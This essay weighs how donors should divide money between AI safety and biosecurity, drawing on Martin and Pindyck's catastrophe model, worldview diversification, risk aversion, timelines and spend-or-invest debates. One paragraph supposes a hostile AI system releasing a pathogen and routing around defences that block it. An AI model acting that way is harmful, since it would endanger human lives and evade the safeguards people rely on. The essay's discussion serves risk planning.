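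If attacks become easier, both budgets become more valuable, but biosecurity's value rises by a larger proportion. Suppose the 3-to-1 ratio consists of 2.5 units of danger from AI alone, 0.5 from pandemics that need no AI, and 0.5 from pandemics that AI makes possible. The last 0.5 counts towards both causes because safeguards on AI models and defences against disease can each reduce it. If easier attacks raised that part to 1.5 units, the ratio would become 4 to 2, and the best split would be about $667 million for AI safety and $333 million for biosecurity.

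AI may also strengthen defence, which could raise or lower biosecurity's share of the budget. 80,000 Hours mentions systems that screen DNA orders and others that could monitor research papers, purchases and laboratory activity for signs of a weapons programme. If such tools doubled what each biosecurity dollar achieved, the ratio would be 3 to 2 and biosecurity's share would rise to $440 million. If companies instead developed the tools without donors' help and halved the biological danger, the ratio would be 6 to 1 and biosecurity's share would fall to $29 million.

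A hostile AI system might release a pathogen. Respirators, clean air and early detection would then protect against AI as well, which is a reason to spend more on biosecurity. The tournament's experts gave a 12 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3 percent chance of one from engineered pathogens. A defence that halved the second risk would reduce it by 1.5 percentage points. If a fifth of AI catastrophes were caused by a pathogen, the same defence could reduce the AI risk by another 1.2 points, or by 0.6 points if the AI system found another method in half of the cases where the defence blocked it. Even the smaller figure would raise biosecurity's weight by 40 percent and its share of the budget to about $309 million.

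Controlling AI would also lower biological risk, which is a reason to give AI safety a larger share of the budget. 80,000 Hours proposes licences for the most advanced models, legal liability for developers, and restricting the most dangerous abilities to vetted users. If such measures removed all the danger from AI-enabled pandemics, biosecurity's remaining weight would halve. But the measures would do nothing about natural pandemics or attacks planned without AI, and a model is hard to restrict once people have downloaded it.

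### Why catastrophes cannot be judged one at a time

Preventing one catastrophe can also make it harder to afford preventing another. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves every project whose benefit exceeds its cost, but *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that this rule can fail when projects are large enough to change a society's total consumption. The paper measured a project's benefit by willingness to pay, the largest share of its consumption that society would give up to remove a danger.

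In their simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve consumption at a future date unless society prevents them. Welfare is

−(1 ÷ consumption now + 1 ÷ consumption later).

Suppose society would give up at most 40 percent of its present and future consumption to prevent either of two identical catastrophes. It would give up at most 60 percent to prevent both, not 80, because people who have already made one large sacrifice suffer more from the next. If preventing each catastrophe costs 35 percent of consumption, each project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own. But society should prevent only one, because welfare is then −4.62, compared with −4.73 if it prevents both and −5 if it prevents neither.

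For several dangers, the best set of projects is the one that maximises

(1 + sum of benefits) ÷ product of (1 + cost) for each project,

with benefits and costs converted into proportional changes in wellbeing. Benefits add up, but costs multiply. Suppose preventing one danger has a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5, while preventing each of two smaller ones has a benefit of 0.6 and a cost of 0.25. Preventing only the large danger scores 1.33, and preventing all three scores 1.37. Preventing only the two smaller ones scores 1.41. A government that dealt with the largest danger first and then considered the others would miss the best answer.

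Martin and Pindyck also applied the rule to seven dangers, including bioterrorism but not AI, using rough figures that they call speculative. Preventing bioterrorism would cost 3 percent of consumption. A moderately risk-averse society would be willing to pay 4.7 percent and a highly risk-averse one 7.9 percent, so prevention passed the ordinary test in both cases. But it belonged in the best set of projects only when society was moderately risk-averse. When society was highly risk-averse, the other projects were a better use of the consumption given up.

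The problem hardly arises for a private donor, since $1 billion is only about 0.001 percent of world output. The donor can just equalise marginal returns between the two causes. The problem matters to governments considering budgets as large as those in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which would justify giving up a tenth of consumption to make AI safe. A country that did so would be poorer, and would have to take that into account when assessing its pandemic budget.

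In Martin and Pindyck's model, a second catastrophe can raise the value of preventing the first, because survivors are poorer and value protection more. In their example, willingness to pay to prevent the first rises from 33 to 40 percent when the second is added. If either danger could kill everyone, a second danger would instead lower the value of preventing the first. With a 20 percent risk from each, removing one raises the chance of survival by 16 percentage points, from 64 to 80 percent, and removing the other as well adds 20 points. Because removing one risk makes removing the other more valuable, funders have a reason to work on both, but it is very weak at the extinction risks the tournament experts estimated, 3 percent for AI and 1 percent for pathogens.

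Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that prevents two catastrophes as a single project with the combined benefit. A foundation with separate teams can easily fail to do this. Suppose each team requires a $1 million grant to do at least 10 units of good, and a $1 million test of AI models for dangerous biological knowledge would do 6 units for each cause. Both teams would reject it, although it would do 12 units in total. A small joint budget for such projects would avoid this mistake.

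### Worldview diversification

Weighting AI safety over biosecurity by 3 to 1 is a guess, and averaging several guesses can mislead. Suppose a funder thinks 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 are equally likely. If biosecurity's weight is 1 in both cases, AI safety's averages 5, and the best split is $933 million for AI safety and $67 million for biosecurity. If AI safety's weight is 1 in both cases, biosecurity's is either one-ninth or 1, so the ratio of the average weights is 1.8 to 1 and the best split is $629 million to $371 million. The funder therefore has to decide whether the doubt is about the danger from AI or the danger from pathogens, and may have no good basis for deciding.

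Karnofsky proposed worldview diversification in 2016 for disagreements of this kind. He defines a worldview as a set of debatable but plausible beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The funder gives substantial resources to each worldview it finds highly plausible, without trying to settle which is right. This also builds expertise in several fields, which helps if the funder later changes its mind.

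The split between AI safety and biosecurity depends heavily on which worldviews the budget is divided between. On the tournament's forecasts, AI ranks first whether or not future generations count, so dividing the budget between those two moral views does little for biosecurity. Biosecurity gains much more if the budget is divided between people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. If believers in a 9 to 1 ratio and believers in a 1 to 1 ratio each controlled $500 million, the first group would spend everything on AI safety and the second everything on biosecurity.

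The main objection to worldview diversification is that the split depends on how the funder counts worldviews. If the people who favour a 1 to 1 ratio divided into two camps over an unrelated question, and each of the three resulting camps received a third of the money, biosecurity's share would rise from $500 million to $600 million with no new evidence. The funder can instead weight each view by its plausibility, but it was unsure of those probabilities to begin with. Worldview diversification is a reasonable safeguard against overconfidence, but it can't show that any particular split is right.

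### Aversion to risk and ambiguity

A funder may also prefer safer bets to those with the highest expected value. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a talk on research by Rethink Priorities, reported that risk aversion sometimes strengthens the case for reducing existential risk and sometimes favours other causes, such as global health.

Risk aversion can favour either field, depending on what the funder wants to avoid. A funder most concerned about the worst outcomes will give extra weight to extinction, which favours AI safety. One most concerned about wasting money or doing harm will prefer biosecurity measures such as respirators and clean indoor air, which have clearer benefits and little chance of backfiring. Ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, also favours biosecurity, at least for measures that help against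 ordinary pandemics.

Clatterbuck stresses the chance of doing harm. In one scenario, her colleague Laura Duffy gave a project a 20 percent chance of affecting existential risk at all, and a 55 percent chance that any effect would be good. If good and bad effects were equally large, the expected harm would cancel about four-fifths of the expected benefit. Duffy assumed that a harmful effect would be smaller than a good one, which makes the project look better. For projects like this, careful selection matters more than a larger budget.

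Critics object that this kind of caution can put the donor's record ahead of the people the donor wants to help. Suppose one grant saves ten people for certain and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 2,000, or 20 on average. If 10,000 donors faced separate choices like this, they would save 100,000 people by all choosing the certain grant, and almost certainly far more by all choosing the other. The objection is less convincing for AI safety, where grants share many assumptions and thousands may fail together if those assumptions are wrong.

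### Short and long AI timelines

Funders also hedge between short and long AI timelines, which are forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. One Coefficient Giving team plans for transformative AI to arrive within the next few years, while its other AI teams hedge across different dates. Short timelines favour projects that finish quickly, such as safety experiments on current models, while long timelines leave time to train students and build institutions. In biosecurity, short timelines favour equipment that can be in place before AI makes attacks easier, over research that would take a decade.

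The split between short and long timelines should depend on how effective the money would be in each case, as well as on how likely each case is. Suppose a funder gives short timelines a 30 percent chance and has separate projects for each case. If money for the short-timeline projects is half as effective as money for the others, the weights are 0.15 and 0.7, so the short-timeline projects should receive about 18 percent of total spending. If it is twice as effective, perhaps because few others fund such work, the weights are 0.6 and 0.7 and the share rises to about 46 percent. The main objection to hedging is therefore that nobody knows how the effectiveness of money changes when time is short. Projects that help in either case avoid much of this problem.

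### Spend now or invest?

A donor can also invest the money and give later. With logarithmic returns, waiting a year multiplies the good that a small donation does by

s × (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g),

where r is the return on the investment, g is the growth in everyone else's giving, and s is the chance that money can still help a year from now. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts donations to AI safety at about $9 million in 2017, and Coefficient Giving alone plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. That is growth of roughly 70 percent a year. If it continued, an investment would have to return more than 70 percent a year to justify waiting.

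In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss a period in which AI systems do AI research and improve very quickly. They think a philanthropist who expects such an explosion could plausibly multiply an investment 10 to 100 times, and should spend most of the money during the explosion instead of before it. By then, AI could replace the researchers and managers who are now hard to hire, and donors could direct it to neglected work, including defences against biological attack.

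The episode also gives several reasons to doubt that donors should wait. New donors may crowd out those who waited. A donor's values may also drift over the years, though an irrevocable transfer to an independent foundation could guard against that. MacAskill worries that large-scale philanthropy may depend on learning from experience, which no amount of AI labour can speed up. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors.

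*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is a reply on behalf of Manifund, a platform that distributes donations. MacAskill's draft suggested that a large donor might give 5 percent of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thought 30 to 50 percent would be better, because most future donors who expect an intelligence explosion already hold AI shares, so their money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all the funding. If the donor saved the money instead and it grew tenfold, it would be worth $10 billion. But if the $100 billion a year that other donors may soon have available also grew tenfold, that $10 billion would be 1 percent of a $1 trillion total.

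This argument is strong if the new money goes to the same causes. But if only 1 percent of the $1 trillion went to AI safety and biosecurity, the $10 billion would again be half of the total, so waiting would not have reduced its share. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year once both companies are public, but much of that could go to medicine or global poverty.

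Carol N agrees with Coefficient Giving that organisations need time to grow, and adds that donors need practice and should spend while people still have influence over AI. In a comment on the post, Denkenberger notes that factory pilots have long lead times. He wants protection against disasters in place well before advanced AI arrives, because he expects the risks of pandemics and nuclear war to rise sharply around then. This is a good reason to build biosecurity equipment early, even for a donor who is saving other money for later.

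Denkenberger also quoted the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks money saved for the intelligence explosion will arrive too late to affect the outcome, or when funding is already plentiful. Carol N traces part of the disagreement to a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks that futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, so steering towards the best of them could be worth more than preventing extinction. A donor who agrees has more reason to save money for later than one whose aim is to prevent a catastrophe.

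Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has chosen to spend faster on AI safety. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025. A typical grant there now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, the organisation approved $10 million for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety.

Staff time limits how much a funder can grant. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, says they closed an open call for proposals so that they could spend more time filling gaps in the field, though they would have preferred to do both. If nobody has time to assess another $100 million of proposals, a donor can pay for more grantmakers, or invest the money and lose little by granting it later.

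Large donors can partly avoid the choice. Funding AI safety nonprofits until superintelligence arrives would cost about $7 billion in today's money, according to an informal estimate from 2026. That is a small fraction of what donors may eventually have. If the estimate is roughly right, donors could pay for today's good projects and still save most of their wealth to buy computing power later. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that investments grow faster than the nonprofits' needs.

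### Holding shares in AI companies

Donors who delay giving must also decide how to invest the money in the meantime. Much of the money likely to go to AI safety is in AI companies' shares, so if a donor holds these shares too, their wealth will rise and fall with other donors' wealth.

Suppose a donor holds $1 million of shares that are equally likely to rise to $3 million or fall to $200,000. If they rise, other donors' yearly giving becomes $3 billion, and if they fall, it becomes $200 million. The shares will be worth $1.6 million on average, but selling them now and holding the $1 million in cash would do about 2.7 times as much good, because the donor would have more to give when the field was short of funds.

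Keeping the shares would do more good than selling them if money were much more useful when AI companies were thriving. That is possible, since rapid progress in AI could bring both high profits and greater danger. In this example, money would have to be more than six times as useful in the prosperous case, leaving aside the effect of other donors' giving.
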